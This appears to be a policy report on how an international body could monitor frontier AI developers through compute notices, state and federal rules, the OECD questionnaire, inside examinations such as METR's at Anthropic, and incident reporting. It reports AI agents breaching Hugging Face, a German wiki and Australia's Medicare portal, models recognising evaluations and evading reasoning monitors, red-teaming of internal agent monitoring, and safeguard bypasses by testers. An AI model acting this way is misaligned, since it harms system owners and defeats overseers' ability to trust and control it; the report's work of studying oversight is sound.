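Legislators use compute thresholds because compute is known early. Regulating by capability would be more direct, as the 2024 paper acknowledges, but governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release. The paper describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard and predicts that thresholds will rise so that they cover only a few frontier systems.

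The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above that threshold to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California adopted the same number, while the EU kept 10^25. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it takes about 17 months to grow tenfold, which is the difference between the two thresholds (log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years). Both thresholds are now far below the compute used in frontier training runs. The Omnibus did not change the EU threshold, although the Commission can do so without a new law.

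A monitoring body can tolerate a low compute threshold because filing a notice is a small burden for a developer. But knowing only that a model has crossed the threshold becomes less useful each year, and an office that receives dozens of notices needs each model's total compute to know which ones matter. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of its capability with far less compute. A monitoring body should therefore ask for the total compute and the name of any larger model that helped produce the new one.

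### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or have begun to, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but they don't have to announce a training run.

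SB 53 is unusual in covering internal deployment. The published framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models in-house, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of such risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, and the office has little experience of judging what it receives. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for companies of this size.

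New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's statute, so it probably treats internal use similarly. Developers will send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has experience with confidential filings. Both states also require developers to report serious safety incidents.

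A federal challenge could still overturn either law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws, so a monitoring body that relied on California's reports would risk losing them.

### What Washington gets by agreement

No federal statute yet requires a developer to notify anyone of a training run. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on frontier models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the order's framework as voluntary but says it could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Officials use a classified process to assess a model's hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Mondaq's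 *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* notes that the section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

Officials presented the finished framework to the leading companies in August and did not plan to publish it. Most of what is known comes from unnamed sources quoted in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Models with downloadable weights seem to fall outside it, including the Chinese models that worry US officials most.

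During the review, companies would reportedly hold the model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access to it. If so, American officials can restrict a model's internal use for up to a month, a power the European and Californian laws do not include. But officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, and by that stage a company's staff may have been using earlier versions for months.

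Critics disagree about what is wrong with the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington non-profit, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought a licensing regime was being created in secret. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge, and her bipartisan FRONTIER Act would provide for one. The secrecy also means that foreign regulators cannot know which models the US government has examined or what it found.

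The White House accord of 29 September gives the government even less. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: internal monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board, which receives all the reports. The accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no government-appointed auditor or common test method.

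Even so, if the companies keep their word, the accord will produce new documents. The EU's AI Office can demand any information it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the AI Act, and that could well include an auditor's report to an American board on a model the company also sells in Europe. The EU might therefore learn more from the accord than the US government does.

### The OECD's questionnaire

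In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, named after the Hiroshima summit. The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies fill in a common questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations, including American and Japanese ones, took part in the first round that April.

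The companies' answers describe policies, with few numbers, and the OECD does not check them. But anyone in any country can read them, and companies already have a routine for producing them. The OECD could easily add a few factual questions, such as whether a company is using a more capable model in-house than any it has released, and for how long. A company might refuse to answer, but readers would see the blank beside other companies' answers.

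| Arrangement | Who receives the information | When | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European AI Office, with a public list of models | Within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^25 FLOP | Doubtful if the company never sells the model in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | The public and the state's emergency office | At release; risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Yes, in confidential summaries |
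| New York's RAISE Act | The public and a state financial regulator | From January 2027 | Probably as in California |
| Federal early access | NSA and other federal officials | Up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | Reported limits on staff use during review |
| White House accord | The company's own board | No fixed schedule | Controls apply during training as well |
| OECD questionnaire | The public | When the company chooses to report | Whatever the company chooses to describe |

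### What Anthropic told investors

In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, written for investors, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic based its judgement on its rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had "observed from current models".

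American securities law, not an AI law, required the company to disclose that publicly, or at least made it risky not to. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and investors can sue over a false statement or a misleading omission. The company itself has almost no defence, even if the error was innocent. The sums at stake are far greater than California's $1 million. The filing is public, so officials in Nairobi and Washington can read it on the same day.

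These filings are written for investors, so Anthropic's statement about the threshold reveals little about which models its staff use or how. Companies also list even remote dangers in them to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about what might happen is much weaker evidence than a statement of fact. Anthropic's statement falls between the two because it reports a decision the company has made about its own expectations. State laboratories and privately owned companies don't file such documents. But reading the filings that do exist is one of the cheapest ways to monitor AI developers, and SpaceX's prospectus has already supplied the chip counts for Colossus 2.

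### One report, three destinations

Suppose an American developer notifies the AI Office of a new model. The Office asks for the documentation and learns that training took 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Officials in Washington and Tokyo and the UN's Scientific Panel would also like to know the figure.

All of them can read the model's name on the Commission's public list, but the compute figure may be confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges everyone who applies the Act to protect the confidentiality of what they learn, and *Recital 167* lists the interests at stake, including trade secrets, public and national security, and classified information. A compute total is very probably a trade secret under EU law, since the company keeps it secret, takes steps to do so, and benefits commercially because rivals do not know it. However, the EU's trade secrets directive does not override rules that allow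 public authorities to disclose what businesses have told them. Whether the figure can be shared therefore depends on what the AI Act allows.

Article 78(5) of the Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities of third countries" if the exchange is necessary and an arrangement with those countries guarantees adequate confidentiality. A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) criticised the Act for failing to separate public disclosure, which can help competitors, from confidential disclosure to regulators bound by strict duties. Article 78(5) does make that distinction, at least for foreign regulators.

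Washington would have difficulty finding a regulatory authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement and regulates nobody, and the NSA is an intelligence agency. The Commerce Department, the Center's parent, regulates exports, so it might qualify. Europeans would also ask what they were getting in return. Federal officials accept early access on terms that include nondisclosure and limits on use (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and the assessment process is classified. Brussels could end up sending American officials the figures on American companies and receiving nothing back.

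A confidentiality arrangement with Japan looks easier to reach. Japan's AI safety institute is not a regulator either, but the country's economy ministry is, and Japan and the EU have a record of accepting each other's safeguards. In 2019 the Commission recognised Japan's protection of personal data as adequate. An arrangement for AI would protect different information, but officials on both sides know how to negotiate one.

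The Scientific Panel cannot use this route because it is not a regulatory authority of any country. A new monitoring body that governments founded by declaration would have the same problem. A treaty would change that, because agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU legislation. The founders of a body meant to receive regulators' files should write a right to those files into a treaty and get the EU to join.

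The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Office receives no reports on them. The EU treaties also allow a member state to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

Whether officials can share a figure also depends on which power they used to obtain it. The Omnibus provides that information collected under the AI Office's new powers over AI systems "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". If inspectors found the figure of 3 × 10^27 while examining the developer's chatbot, passing it to a UN panel would be hard to justify. If they obtained the same figure through a request about the model, only Article 78 would apply. Officials who hope to share information should therefore consider which power to use before requesting it. They must also delete data once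 they no longer need it for its original purpose, so the Office can't keep everything until there is a treaty.

The simplest way around these limits is to get the developer's consent. When the Commission and American antitrust authorities review the same merger, the companies often sign waivers that let the two sides compare confidential files, because a coordinated review is quicker. The AI Office could add a similar waiver to its notification form, with a box to tick for each foreign authority or international body. Developers who expect to face several regulators would have some reason to agree.

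Otherwise the Office can share totals, but there are so few developers that a total could reveal one company's figure. If the Office published the combined compute of two companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Statistical offices often refuse to publish any number based on fewer than three contributors. Publishing the number of models in each range of compute is also safer than publishing their combined compute. The Office might report that in six months it received notice of nine models, five between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and four above 10^26. A monitor would learn how many large runs had taken place, which outsiders have struggled to estimate since developers stopped publishing the figures. It would not learn whether one of the four was ten times larger than the rest, because the Office could not put a single model in its own range without identifying the developer.

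Under California's statute, state officials may pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but the list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments.

### What developers may tell each other

Developers could also warn one another without going through a government, but American antitrust law makes them nervous about doing so. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors attract suspicion when they discuss how much to produce or when to produce it.

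On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Eleven days after the suit, the companies promised in the White House accord to meet regularly on safety standards.

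Amodei and Altman may both be right, because they could be talking about different kinds of conversation. An agreement to pause training is an agreement to limit output, which courts treat severely, so a waiver would matter. A warning that agents have found a way out of a common type of test environment has little to do with price or output. The information a monitor would most like developers to pool, such as the size and timing of planned training runs, falls between these two cases, and competitors could easily use it to coordinate.

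Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent for such guidance in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A year later Congress passed a legal exemption for such sharing, but it had an expiry date and lapsed for some weeks in 2025 before Congress revived it. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than a legal exemption, but it does not prevent private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing.

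A monitoring body could lower the antitrust risk by acting as an intermediary between the companies. For years the American agencies treated exchanges of price and cost data among health care providers as safe if a third party collected the figures, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, none of them accounting for more than a quarter of any statistic. The Justice Department withdrew that policy in 2023, saying it was out of date, but the conditions still show what worries antitrust lawyers. Frontier developers would struggle to meet them, because there are barely five and one or two probably account for more than a quarter of the compute. A three-month delay would be harmless for statistics on training runs but would make a warning about an escaped agent useless, so the two kinds of exchange need separate rules. Developers with European customers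 must also comply with EU competition law, even if they have an American waiver.

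## Testing models and examining developers from inside

To check a developer's report, a monitoring body has to examine the model or the company. Outside examiners already do both. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests models and sends staff to work inside developers. Neither has a legal right of access, and companies let them in voluntarily. In 2026, the US government also repeatedly limited who could use or test American models.

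### Five levels of access

| Access | What the examiner can establish | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What any customer can make the model do | Abilities that the safeguards block, and every unreleased model |
| Early access before release | The same, before customers arrive | Earlier use inside the company |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got round its protections | How well the protections work |
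| Internal models and their raw reasoning | What staff can already use, and the text a model writes while working on a problem | Why the models improved |
| Internal data and staff | How fast the company is progressing, and what its researchers think is responsible | Whatever the company withholds |

Safeguards make the public product a poor guide to what a model can do. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the skill or has only learned to refuse. Testers can find out by using a version without safeguards, and the answer matters because attackers can get past safeguards. By December 2025 the UK institute had found a way round the protections of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But finding a method that worked against a model's safety rules in general had become harder,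 taking its staff several hours instead of minutes.

Early access before a model's release comes too late to cover its use inside the company, and METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage the risks. METR got more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR's staff access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

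Even a tester with good access depends partly on what the developer tells them. For instance, a tester may need to know whether the company trained the model on the tasks in the test, and usually only the company can say. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist" and reported that the answers increased its confidence that the results were not misleading (METR, 2025).

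### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough published examination of a frontier developer from inside is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined whether Anthropic's research had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. At that rate, examining five developers twice a year would take around six full-time staff, a small number for an international body.

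METR's list of what its staff saw includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Anthropic refused a small number of requests that it considered too sensitive.

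METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade, was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or by 3 times. Nobody knows how far the gains carry over to messier work.

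Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training finished between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that with released models alone, someone could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

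*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. A monitoring body could ask every developer for these dates with one line on a form such as the OECD's questionnaire.

The result has some weaknesses. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, so the scores are Anthropic's own. Reasonable changes to the analysis produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. It offered two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

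The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and Thomas Kwa of METR has argued separately that writing more code with AI does not speed up research by the same amount. A standard formula shows why. If AI does a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

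overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k).

If half the work goes twelve times faster, the whole goes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.042), or about 1.85, times faster. The one-half share is an assumption, so the closeness to METR's 1.9 is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how some tasks can speed up twelvefold while the company speeds up only about twofold.

### What Anthropic took out

METR submitted an assessment of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, but could not describe the evidence itself.

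Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a fair reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a public authority with a duty of secrecy. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full text. A monitoring body should ask for the unredacted version in confidence.

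Anthropic also dropped, halfway through, a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached any conclusion. This seems more worrying than the redactions, because the examiner knows what was redacted, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what the check would have found.

One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

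Later terms look better. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without prior approval, and the company may redact only limited material such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. These terms won't really be tested until the six want to publish a number that Anthropic would prefer to keep private. McCandlish has said this arrangement is separate from the acceleration study.

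### The two versions of the August report

In August Anthropic published its own risk report. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the 186-page report disclosed a model more capable than any the company had released. In the public text, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR's staff also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought it more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, quotes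 METR's conclusion that the public text "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The public sentence was not clearly false, since 1.97 is less than two, and a regulator with only the published report would have had no reason to question it. Discovering this required someone who could read both versions and was free to say that they differed. A monitoring body could do the same for every developer without revealing any secret numbers.

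In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the risk report's February edition did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. On 10 November, five days after METR's review appeared, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

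### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind gave a very different account in October 2026. It reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

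The two accounts don't show that Anthropic is progressing faster than DeepMind. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's own past pace, which METR warned may have been unusually slow. For example, if Anthropic's score used to rise by 8 points a year and now rises by 16, while DeepMind's has risen by 16 all along, Anthropic would have doubled its pace only to match DeepMind's. The companies also use different indexes, and an outsider checked only one of the accounts.

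A monitor could conclude that Anthropic has probably accelerated, and that DeepMind says it has not. To go further, it would need both companies' scores on one index over the same dates, including unreleased models, and an examiner allowed to see how each company arrived at its figures. Public data isn't enough, because it can show that models are improving faster but not whether AI is now doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration across the industry in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

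Kavukcuoglu's remark may reflect a change in DeepMind's position within weeks, or he may have meant something looser than what the October account described. An examiner with access to staff could have asked him which.

### The June export controls

Anthropic's willingness to admit outsiders has little effect if the US government objects. According to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 barred only foreign citizens from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time.

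*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the order to a tip from an Amazon researcher, passed on by Amazon's chief executive, that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on sale for months. It also called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and on 30 June he lifted the rest of the order.

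The department's authority to do this is unsettled. Export controls deal with goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but Anthropic's models stay on computers in the United States while customers abroad send them questions. Reddie asks what counts as an export in that case, and the episode ended without an answer. Governments that want their testers to use American models therefore cannot be sure that a court would protect their access.

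To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, coordinate release procedures with the US government for current and future models, and report malicious activity to federal officials immediately, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). The US government learned more about Anthropic through the dispute, but European governments did not.

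The French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned at the VivaTech conference that a "kill switch" of this kind threatened work in mathematics and the sciences, since European laboratories have no equivalent models. The calls for European alternatives that followed were mostly about research and business, though regulators had a problem too. The EU's AI Office can require a developer to let it test a model, but a company under an American order like June's would have to disobey either the EU or the United States.

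### Britain loses its early access, then gets it back

The UK institute tested Anthropic's models before each release until 1 September 2026, when the company launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models on 22 September. It also cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from foreign partners until American authorities had tested them.

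A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the UK institute's testing of GPT-6 Astra before release, unless American officials had finished with that model in time. METR, an American nonprofit, published its own pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so it had examined a model that the US government was reportedly keeping from the UK institute.

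No law appears to have obliged the companies to comply with the White House's request. OpenAI had complied with an earlier request in June, when it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, Khaleej Times reported. Both companies were preparing to sell shares and had been through difficult months with the administration, so a request was probably enough.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed course on Britain's testing of AI models, according to the Reuters story *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change the next day. He credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit. Asked whether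 the arrangement would last, he said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on somebody else's technology.

Britain lost early access for about six weeks despite having the world's best-funded government testing agency, long-standing agreements with the companies and a close alliance with Washington. An international body would need a written exemption from Washington, and that exemption should therefore include a notice period before anyone can withdraw it. The body should also plan what it will publish if its access stops.

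### The network of institutes

Government AI testers already have an international network, though China is not a member. In November 2024, institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States met in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", a word the British and American institutes had also dropped from their names.

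The members have run several joint tests. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on several languages, and on how often it made things up when answering from a given text. A second exercise compared models' safety across ten languages, and a third, in 2025, tested AI agents, including how they handled sensitive information and how well they could hack. The members mostly learned about testing itself, including that small differences in how each team set up the same test could change the score. Two governments may therefore report different results for a model because they set up the test differently.

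The first exercise used Llama, whose weights were free to download, so it required no confidential information. The founding text, agreed in Seoul in May 2024, is a statement of intent and does not oblige members to share anything. Members can exchange methods, benchmarks and results for public models. But a developer that allows a confidential pre-release test gives access to one institute on that institute's terms, so Kenya's officials, for example, have no right to see the results of a UK test.

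Closer sharing did work between two members. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute had its own arrangement with the companies, so neither was giving confidential information to an institute without one. An international body could copy this by asking a developer to sign one agreement that names several institutes. The September episode suggests that Washington would want a say in which institutes are named.

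Some expertise also spreads through METR, which works with the UK institute, gives technical help to the European AI Office and has run pilots with most of the leading American developers. It cannot pass on confidential findings, but its staff know which questions produced useful answers.

### What a test can't settle

Breaking into a test network proves that a model can do it, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails a hacking task in all 100 attempts, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 3%, because a model with a 3% success rate would still fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A company that later set 10,000 agents on similar tasks could see up to 300 successes.

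Even that bound holds only for the conditions of the test. A model that fails may succeed with better tools, more time or a more skilful operator, and companies can run their own models on a scale that outside testers can't. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the difference at roughly 10,000 times more compute. The figure was offhand, but a tenth of it would still matter. Testers should publish how many attempts they made and how much they spent on each, so that readers can judge how much a failure shows.

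Tests can also overstate a model's ability. METR found in 2025 that an AI agent's code for real software tasks often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. Models are also close to the maximum score on Anthropic's benchmarks, which can't measure improvement beyond that point.

Models have become better at telling when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, recorded more signs that the model knew it was in an evaluation. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

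A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, or hold back an ability, so good behaviour and failure at a task are both harder to interpret. If it shows a dangerous ability, that ability is real whether or not the model recognised the test. Monitors should therefore give more weight to alarming results than to reassuring ones, and should say so when they publish.

A company's records of what its models do in ordinary work are better evidence of their conduct, because there is no test for the models to recognise. Only an examiner inside the company can read those records, and they are only as good as the systems that collect them. METR spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.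 OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this when Bot Mutiny was written.

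## Collecting reports of incidents

An AI agent that breaks into someone else's computers leaves traces there as well as in its developer's logs. A monitoring body can therefore hope for reports from both the victim and the developer, unlike with training runs or internal deployment.

A system for collecting incident reports needs a definition of which incidents are reportable, a duty to report, a deadline, a named recipient, an investigation and a rule on what to publish. These parts depend on each other. A strict deadline achieves little if the definition excludes most incidents or if the recipient checks for reports only once a day.

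### What counts

The OECD calls an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If the event could plausibly have led to such harm, it calls it a hazard. The EU's term "serious incident" covers similar kinds of harm but requires them to be more severe, such as death or the "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. California's "critical safety incident" requires death or injury, unless a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

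These definitions suit accidents with victims. If an AI agent reads files without permission but hurts nobody, the event is at most a hazard under the OECD's definition and usually falls outside the two laws.

Some US lawmakers would also exclude tests from reporting requirements. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require developers to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happened outside structured testing. Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, but OpenAI would not have had to report it because it happened during a structured test.

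OpenAI's definition is wider. The policy it published on 16 September includes incidents that harmed no one and covers every stage from development to public use, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026).

### Press reports, legal reports and company disclosures

| Source | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
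| OECD incident monitor | News coverage of harm or a plausible risk of it | None | The public |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious harm, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Two to 15 days, depending on the type | European AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency office |
| OpenAI's policy | Behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits | Six or 12 business days, none for complex cases | The public |

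The OECD's monitor uses software to sort news articles and group those about the same event. It doesn't need companies' cooperation and can cover countries that would never join a reporting scheme. But it contains only what journalists have found out, and its coverage is better in places with an active press. Journalists do sometimes report events that companies have not disclosed. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and that OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

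Reports required by law are more dependable because companies can be fined for leaving things out, but little of their content becomes public. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. A foreign government therefore learns of a particular case only if the regulator is allowed to share it and chooses to.

Companies' own disclosures contain the most detail, but the companies choose which cases to disclose. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any OpenAI employee can flag an incident, and investigators then put it on one of three tracks. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more work within 12. Cases that affect a third party, which outsiders most need to know about, go on the slow track, which has no fixed timetable.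 A victim may need time to fix a vulnerability before the case is published, but that doesn't justify delaying a confidential warning to the victim or its government.

### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November. Dates are in Australian time.

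| Date | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, got into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review of past agent runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | OpenAI |
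| 11 September | Agency staff found the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | The team confirmed the weakness, and the agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre | Two agencies |
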